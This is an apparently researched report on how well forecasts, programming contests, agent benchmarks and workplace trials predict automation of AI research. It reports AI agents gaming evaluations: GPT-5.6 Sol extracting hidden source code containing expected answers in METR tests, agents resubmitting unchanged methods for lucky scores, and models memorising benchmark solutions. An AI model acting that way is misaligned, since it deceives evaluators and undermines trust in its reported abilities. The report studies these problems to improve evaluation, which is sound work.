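In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced its targets for automating research. Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026. It aimed to have a "fully automated AI researcher", a system that could complete larger research projects by itself, by March 2028. He called these internal goals and said the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman said the company had "set goals and missed them miserably before".

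Pachocki measured the models' progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. He put it at about five hours, and said this was visible in models matching the best people in competitions such as the IOI. This is the clearest case of a developer treating contest results as a leading indicator of research automation, but the inference is weaker than it sounds, because a five-hour day at the IOI has three separate problems, an average of 100 minutes each. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can work on one task for five hours, let alone on a research task that nobody has fully specified.

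In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the intern target by its own measurements. In the livestream, neither speaker had said how large an acceleration would be "meaningful". A company that sets the threshold after seeing its results has much freedom to decide whether it passed. OpenAI could have made the test firmer by fixing a figure in 2025, perhaps a research uplift of 1.3, and then comparing similar projects with and without the system, given the same chips.

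The 2028 target is vaguer still. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman would rather aim for an automated researcher and "define what that means" than seek a definition of artificial general intelligence that satisfies everyone. The target is more concrete than artificial general intelligence, but it still needs a test. OpenAI could give the system unpublished research questions and a fixed amount of computing power, then ask outside researchers to judge its reports alongside human ones without knowing which were which. Some projects would have to start without a question, because a researcher, unlike an intern, must be able to choose what to study.

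### Outside forecasters

Forecasters with no commercial stake in AI were not reliably more accurate than developers. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of laboratory leaders' claims that superintelligence is imminent.

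The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* was too cautious about contest programming. Every model that Zheng and colleagues tested in mid-2025 had scored zero on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, and the panel expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one of the benchmark's problem sets, more than twice the panel's forecast, though its score might differ on another set.

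Forecasts also varied widely around the median, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent by 2030. The institute had found earlier that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, one of them in mathematics. Its short summaries need to be read with some care, however. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that the full report from the same round, published in February 2026, differs greatly from the summary on another question, when AI will outpredict the best human forecasters.

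Other outside forecasts for 2025 were better, and some were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in one survey was about right on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking contests. Epoch AI thinks some respondents judged how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend.

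On SWE-bench Verified, the set of faults in real software, forecasts were too high rather than too low. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5. Respondents to a forecasting survey expected 88 percent by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

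So outsiders underestimated AI on two contest-style benchmarks and overestimated it on one drawn from ordinary software work. This would be expected if AI's contest skill were ahead of its engineering skill, but the evidence is thin. Forecasters were right about FrontierMath, which is also graded automatically. SWE-bench Verified scores were already high, and progress on the last few percent of any benchmark tends to be slow.

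### What an early contest win implies

In about March 2025, Simon Skade, an outside forecaster, gave AI a 10 percent chance of reaching a Codeforces rating of 4000 within nine months, a 50 percent chance within two and a half years and a 90 percent chance within eleven and a half years. OpenAI's win at the ICPC final came six months later, and in *I updated my timelines* Skade treated it as roughly equivalent to a rating of 4000. He concluded that AI was improving faster than he had expected and that competitive programming required less general intelligence than he had expected.

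Treating a win over student teams as equivalent to a 4000 rating is generous. A player with that rating would be 208 points above Benq and would finish ahead of him in about 77 percent of rounds. Google's best estimate five months later was 545 points below 4000. But AI systems beat the world's best at AtCoder in 2026, well before the date Skade had given even odds, so he would have had to reconsider soon anyway.

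A small calculation shows that his two conclusions don't cancel out. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be improving quickly or slowly, and contests are equally likely to require general intelligence or not. Each of the four combinations starts at 25 percent. The middle column of this table gives an invented probability of an early contest win under each combination, and the last column gives the forecaster's updated probability of that combination after seeing such a win.

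| Combination | Chance of an early win | Belief after the win |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, contests require general intelligence | 40% | 24% |
| Fast progress, contests don't | 80% | 48% |
| Slow progress, contests require general intelligence | 5% | 3% |
| Slow progress, contests don't | 40% | 24% |

The forecaster's belief in fast progress rises from 50 to about 73 percent, and so does the belief that contests don't require general intelligence. The forecaster should therefore expect automated research sooner, because AI is probably improving quickly in general. But the probability that progress is fast and contests require general intelligence hardly changes, and only if both are true would winning a contest be strong evidence in itself that a system has the abilities needed for research.

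Skade shortened his own forecasts sharply. His median for when AI could start building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture the sun's energy, fell from 12 years to 3.3, though he said that other evidence had contributed. A commenter replied that superhuman programming was unsurprising, because AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, had shown long before that AI could exceed human limits, and programming has rewards that a computer can easily check. The commenter thought the 2025 results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were more informative, because grading a written proof is less clear-cut. Skade answered that only people who had thought the event unlikely needed to update their views.

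### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

AI developers know things that outsiders don't, as when Altman cited a model ranked around 50th that nobody outside OpenAI had tried. They also have some control over whether their forecasts come true. OpenAI decided which contests to enter and how much computing power to use, and Anthropic can encourage its staff to write code with Claude. Neither company controls what programmers do at a bank or an insurer, and Amodei's forecast was least accurate for businesses like those.

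Developers also profit when people believe their forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic sell programming tools and raise money from investors who expect rapid progress. Redwood Research points out that Amodei had a reason to imply both that his forecast was right and that AI was advancing quickly. It worries less about the overconfident forecast than about his failure to admit clearly that it was wrong. It also trusts precise claims in Anthropic's official documents more than his remarks in interviews.

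A single miss is only weak evidence against a forecaster. Redwood Research interprets "three to six months" as a probability of about 65 percent that the 90 percent mark would arrive within six months. That leaves a 35 percent chance of a miss, which is apparently what happened at Anthropic. A sceptic who had put the chance of a miss at 80 percent would have given that outcome 2.3 times as much probability. This is a modest reason to prefer the sceptic next time, but it would take several such cases to justify ignoring Amodei altogether. Taylor's review finds that most of the forecasts for 2025 it collected were too optimistic, but also notes that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish forecasts.

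Developers' contest forecasts were closer than the panel's, which is a reason to give their forecasts some trust when a program can grade the ability in question. They were extending a series of measurements and using a training method they knew was working. No comparable series exists for choosing research questions. Altman drew this distinction in Tokyo, saying that OpenAI's latest model could "program unbelievably well" but was "not so good at going to invent totally new algorithms". He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to bring that ability, but this is a guess about a different skill from contest programming.

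Amodei was also more confident about tasks whose results can be verified. He told Patel that AI would handle software engineering from start to finish in one or two years, and that he had a little doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as fundamental scientific discoveries. He was nearly certain even of those, because he already saw models carry skills over from verifiable tasks to others. Patel replied that anyone who believed the models generalised so well would have less reason to stress verification. Contest results can't settle this disagreement, because contests are graded and so test only verifiable tasks.

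Forecasts were too early even for results that could be graded or counted. Altman's forecast looked about 11 months ahead, but OpenAI took about 17 to win at AtCoder. The target for an automated researcher was set 29 months ahead, for March 2028, and a proportional delay would move it to the middle of 2029. Amodei allowed six months at most, but after 14 Anthropic was still claiming only "more than 80 percent". A delay in that proportion would move the target for an automated researcher to 2031. Two cases are far too few to correct the target date reliably, and both concern results that someone could count, whereas OpenAI has yet to say how it would recognise an automated researcher.

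## Tests of AI agents on research tasks

Several groups have built tests that are closer to AI research than programming contests are. The tests differ mainly in their grading, which ranges from a program that runs the agent's code and returns a score, as in a contest, to an expert who reads a finished paper and decides whether it deserves publication. By the summer of 2026, agents matched or beat skilled people on many of the tests that a program can grade, but failed the one that experts graded most thoroughly.

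### Repairing existing software

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is based on a fault that developers repaired in an open-source project. The agent gets the original fault report and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the fault. A program then runs the tests that the developers wrote for their own repair, plus older tests to check that nothing else has broken. There is no human baseline in the usual sense, but a person repaired every fault, so the implied human score is 100 percent.

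*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It audited the 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes.

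Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench Verified with one particular repair in mind, unlike contest tests, which any correct program should pass. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 35.5 percent of the audited tasks had tests that relied on function names the task description didn't mention, and 18.8 percent had tests that checked for unrelated features.

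The audit implies that about 82 tasks, or 16 percent, are faulty. An agent that failed all of those and solved everything else would score 84 percent, and the best models were already close to that limit. An agent can exceed it if its correct repairs happen to use the expected names. But the surest way to exceed it is to have memorised the original repairs, and the audit found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini could all reproduce some of them exactly. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore reflect memorisation.

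OpenAI suggested SWE-bench Pro instead, a benchmark from Scale AI that draws on more varied projects. Models that had scored about 70 percent on Verified scored about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. Harder tasks and fewer memorised answers could both explain the drop. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, or around 220 of the 731 public ones that NeuronFeed counts. As in Verified, some of the tests accept only one specific implementation.

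These audits also weaken OpenAI's argument that stronger reasoning improves ordinary engineering, which relied partly on o3 scoring higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified. If o3 had seen more of the repairs in training, memorisation could account for part of that gain. Faulty tests can't have produced it, because both models faced the same ones.

### Machine-learning engineering

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, has seven problems that test agents on training models rather than repairing software. In one, the agent must work out the best settings for a large training run from the results of small ones. In another, it must get an older language model to solve contest problems in the programming language Rust. A program scores the results. For comparison, METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each.

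In the original results, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Agents could write and test a change much faster than people, but gained less from extra time.

The newest published results come from METR (2026), a March post on METR's statistical methods. It compared two Anthropic models on four of the five RE-Bench tasks that METR still uses. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, failed every attempt at one task and passed between a quarter and half of its attempts at the other three. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, passed every attempt at three tasks and 86 percent of its attempts at the fourth. Because descriptions and solutions of these tasks are public, METR asked Anthropic whether it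 had trained on them, and Anthropic said no. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and notes that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation.

OpenAI's MLE-bench is essentially a collection of heuristic contests, drawn from 75 past competitions on the site Kaggle, where entrants train models to make predictions from data. A program compares the agent's result in each competition with the human leaderboard. In 2024, the best agent, built on o1-preview, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9 percent of the competitions.

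PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is harder to grade. The agent has to reproduce the findings of a published AI paper without the original code, and a language model grades the attempt against a detailed list of requirements. The best agent averaged 21.0 percent over 20 papers. On three of the papers, researchers with doctoral training reached 41.4 percent in 48 hours, while o1 reached 26.6 percent. Developers have long since replaced the models in both of these studies, so the scores are only an early baseline.

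Anthropic reports that AI systems could reproduce published results about 20 percent of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. The benchmark appears to be CORE-Bench, an easier relative of PaperBench. CORE-Bench gives the agent a study's own code and data, according to a survey of such tests in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Getting that code to produce the published numbers is useful work, but the original researchers have already made all the scientific decisions.

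Anthropic also gives each new model an in-house test, which Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop* describes. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must speed up the code as much as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic has estimated that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

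The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how slow the code was to begin with. If the fastest possible version were 60 times as fast as the starting code, Mythos Preview would have found nearly all of the available speedup. Engineers have already spent years optimising the code that trains a laboratory's largest models, so even a perfect optimiser might make that code only 30 percent faster. The task measures how well a model finds inefficiencies, which helps a laboratory only to the extent that its own code still has them.

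### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon to compare models from different years on one scale. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade all of them.

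METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which t is the human time for a task and h and β are numbers chosen separately for each model:

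Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80 percent horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In METR's January figures, the 50 percent horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected a mistake in the fitting, which had raised the horizons of recent models by up to a fifth. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these corrected values, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

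| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

The values for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. On this curve, the model's chance of completing a task declines very gradually, from 81 percent for a one-hour task to 66 percent for a four-hour task and 40 percent for a 24-hour task. Anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs the 80 percent horizon or a stricter one. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon rose by a factor of only 1.4, while the 50 percent horizon rose by a factor of 2.4.

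Part of the difference is an artefact of the fitted curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person seconds, and these failures flatten the curve, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent horizon. METR showed this by recalculating the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50 percent horizon, which is the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

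The estimates are weakest for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and no task in the set exceeds 30 hours. About 80 percent of its length estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so the tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated. A few tasks can also change a result a great deal. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench problems.

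METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By May 2026, METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours. METR's next published result was even more uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if METR discards the affected attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

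METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, but METR (2026) complained in January that it is easy to mistake for the length of time an AI system can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

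METR times people who, like new employees, have the right skills but don't know the project. Its tasks are also tidier than most work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

### Unpublished research questions

A few AI-written papers have done well in peer review. A system from Sakana AI submitted three papers to a workshop at a 2025 AI conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at a major language-technology conference the same year, with people helping to prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues urge caution because developers can submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones, and because reviewers disagree a great deal. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same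 papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried another method, which they call shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published, so the agent could not look up the answer. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 worth of model use and additional credit for renting chips. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

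One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build an alarm for a kind of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when new data have made the predictions less accurate, but not when the data have changed harmlessly, and it has to work without access to the correct answers.

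The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature and produced formatted papers. The organisers fixed a bug in the software around the model, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Even so, the paper on personality scored 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the one on the alarm scored 1 ("strong reject").

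The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agent working on the alarm tested six approaches on small or artificial data, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and spent much of the remaining time writing a paper to argue that no such approach could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

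Both agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of starting over. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first set-up had limited the model's performance. This time the agent found a realistic data set, an improvement on the first run, but it ran too few experiments and contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake from the first run, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

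The test covered only two questions, which is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a particular way. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The set-up also required a paper, so an agent with no good result could not just report that. The papers were still weak, since both broke the conference's page limit and reviewers confidently rejected them. But the test doesn't show how agents would do on a more modest question.

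Twelve collaborators made predictions before the results were known. Nine of the 11 who answered the question on engineering expected the agent to get stuck on errors it could not fix. The median chance they gave of a "weak accept" or better was 30 percent. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, but the rejections were roughly what they had expected.

### Research with a score to improve

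Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a different kind of research task. The model had to retrain small language models to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs, revealing personal information or helping with disguised harmful requests.

Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then started over, keeping only a file of notes on what it had tried.

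The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. A method that raised a model's result from 40 to 70 percent achieved half of the possible 60-point improvement, for a value of 0.5. They then took the geometric mean of these values, which is zero if any value is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving some benchmarks and ignoring others. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

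The agents improved the score for all ten behaviours. The leading method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains mostly held up in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are better evidence than high scores on the original benchmarks. The improvements were partial, however. In the published comparisons for false agreement, the complete system closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap.

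For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. After an average of 6.4 hours, the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the researchers worked on. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 2 points, the highest would score about 5 points above the average by luck alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

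Thirty runs started from a human idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. This seems to be only weak evidence against the importance of research taste, because people had already chosen the ten behaviours and the benchmarks. Agents can also abandon a poor starting point quickly when a trial takes half an hour.

Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, whose model they were testing, but they looked hard for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable cheating, perhaps because their agents had no precise score to exploit.

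### What separates the two results

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the results, but the agents worked under very different conditions. Chen and colleagues' agents learned within the hour whether a method had worked, and could see from the leaderboard which one to build on. Each attempt started afresh. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves whether six failed experiments were enough to drop an idea, and whether a reviewer's complaint called for an extra sentence or a new project. They did worst at these decisions, which Chen and colleagues' agents didn't have to make.

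The agents improving model behaviour also needed less originality. For false agreement, 98 percent of their methods were variations on one approach from the literature, and the variety of ideas stayed the same or fell slightly as scores rose. Nguyen criticised the alarm paper partly because so little of it was new.

The alarm question could also have been set as a graded task, because the quality of an alarm is measurable. A common measure is the probability that the alarm rates a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The agent's method scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data. If the organisers had given the agent a score on a hidden set of real cases after each attempt, it might well have produced a better alarm. It would still have needed to explain why the method worked and what was new about it. Nobody has published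 that experiment, which would help to separate the effect of grading from the difficulty of the question.

AI research includes both open-ended questions and work to improve a known score, in proportions that nobody has measured. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading laboratories' progress depends on each. If most of it comes from improving known scores, their result matters less than it appears to.

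*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on research tasks that are hard to supervise, AI systems may produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, so expert grading may miss them. In the shadow evaluations, reviewers who had spent months on the same question caught the errors easily. A laboratory that delegated hundreds of new questions to AI agents would rarely have such reviewers, so it could get worse research than the two papers in those evaluations without knowing it.

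### Did contests come first?

The table gives the dates at which AI met comparable human standards in contests, engineering and research.

| Kind of task | Standard | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | Best student team at the ICPC World Finals | September 2025 |
| Contest | Best finalist in both AtCoder divisions | July 2026 |
| Engineering | Experts on RE-Bench with two hours | 2024 |
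| Engineering | Consistent passes on RE-Bench tasks in METR's suite | February 2026 |
| Engineering | Fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's training code | Between May 2025 and April 2026 |
| Engineering | METR's eight-hour tasks, half of attempts | February 2026 |
| Engineering | METR's eight-hour tasks, 80 percent of attempts | Not reached by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Engineering | Doctoral-level researchers on PaperBench | Not reached in the original 2025 study |
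| Research with a score | Ideas of 28 researchers, without revision | August 2026 |
| Open research | One workshop paper in three above the threshold | 2025 |
| Open research | Acceptance by the original researchers | Not reached by August 2026 |

AI systems did not clearly succeed at programming contests before they succeeded at engineering tasks. Agents outperformed experts on two-hour RE-Bench problems in 2024, the same year OpenAI's system finished in the middle of the field at the IOI. Agents met the stricter standard of passing engineering tasks consistently five months after the ICPC win and five months before the AtCoder finals. Contest results would have given forecasters little or no warning of these engineering milestones. The two abilities seem to have improved together, which would be expected if developers were training both with automatic grading.

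AI succeeded in programming contests before meeting the strictest research standard. The system that won in Tokyo was comparable to GPT-5.6, according to Borys Minaiev of OpenAI, and at about the same time GPT-5.6 Sol made no real progress on the alarm question. Nobody can say how long that lead is until an agent meets the standard, and newer models than those two have already come out. An AI-written workshop paper met a lower research standard in 2025, months before the ICPC win, so which came first depends on the standard used.

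### Do contest scores predict research scores?

Testing whether contest scores correlate with research scores requires many models that have both. The most relevant work on benchmarks in general is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which Chen and colleagues use to compare their models. It combines results from many benchmarks into one number. This works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the index can't show whether contest skill has any special connection with research.

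There are few direct comparisons of models' contest ratings with their time horizons. GPT-4o had an estimated Codeforces rating of 808 and a METR time horizon of about five minutes, while o3 had a rating of 2724 and a horizon of about two hours. This comparison does not control for general ability, and the 2724 rating belongs to an early version of o3 that METR did not test.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are a fairer comparison because both came out in February 2026. Opus 4.6 solved 73 of the 100 contest problems in the GrandCode team's benchmark, and Gemini solved 75. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours on engineering tasks, and Gemini's was between six and seven. If these measurements are right, models with similar contest scores can have time horizons that differ by a factor of nearly two. The measurements may be wrong, though, because Opus 4.6's time horizon falls to about seven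 hours without the public tasks, which is close to Gemini's figure for the full set.

That makes four models, measured on two different contest scales. Even if all four had been on the same scale, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 before a standard test could distinguish it from chance. No correlation can be calculated for open research, because both models that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed. With ten models, the threshold would fall to 0.63, and giving each of them the same unpublished question would cost about $30,000 in model use. Reviewers would be harder to find than the money, because they would have to read ten papers on a question they had already answered.

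## AI at work in software firms and AI laboratories

A test of an AI agent ends when the agent submits its work, but at a company someone then has to check the code, combine it with everyone else's and decide whether to use it. A model that writes good code quickly may therefore increase the amount of finished work much less than its test scores suggest. Trials and company records give some idea of how much of the gain remains in ordinary software development. Most of the evidence on gains in AI research comes from the AI laboratories themselves.

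### Two trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 to test whether AI tools made skilled programmers faster. The researchers recruited 16 developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects were mature, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. The developers completed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

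Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, but it increased the time by 19 percent. After finishing, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence about these people and these tools, but developers have since moved on to much more capable tools. The size of the slowdown was also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers' large error in judging their own speed still matters. A 20 percent saving would have made them 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

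METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for the returning developers runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

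Leaving a single task out of a study can hide a large gain from AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with it and 20 without. AI cuts the total by 28 percent, from 65 hours to 47. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the study, the researchers measure no gain.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't tell how much more.

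The developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they value the tools, but not that the tools make them faster, since the first group had also thought well of tools that slowed them down. AI may also make work less tiring without making it quicker.

Surveys have the same weakness. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The gap is plausible if people use AI for many quick tasks of little value. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Respondents also thought that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two studies covered different people and measured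 different things, but the survey figures are probably too high.

### A company that set out to double its output

Company records avoid some of these problems because they cover work that people were going to do anyway. The most detailed study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a firm that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect.

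The average developer's monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

It is less clear how much of the increase was due to AI. He and colleagues' main estimate compares the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. By this estimate, AI had raised output by 46 percent by April 2026. Everyone shared the rest of the doubling, which AI may or may not have caused. Two other methods, which compare developers only with coworkers who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue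 that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Developers' output rose by only about 12 percent when they first used AI, but had roughly doubled after nine months. Practice could explain the later growth, but so could better models, since Anthropic released three during the study. The researchers tried to separate the two by looking for a jump in output after each release. They found jumps, but also an equally large one after a date in August 2025 when no model had come out. The study therefore can't show that more capable models increased output, the link that matters most for anyone who predicts faster research from better contest results.

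The gain also depended on the age of the code. AI raised output by 44 percent in projects the firm had started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the gain could have been due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects and AI did not help.

Reviewers could not keep up, because the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, leaving each with twice as many. The firm responded mostly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent.

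These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

So far this has done no obvious damage. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But some faults take more than two weeks to appear, and others make code harder to maintain without ever causing a failure. Bug fixes also grew faster than changes overall, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

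The firm's spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, which is very little compared with a programmer's salary. The scarce resource at this firm was the attention of people who could judge the code.

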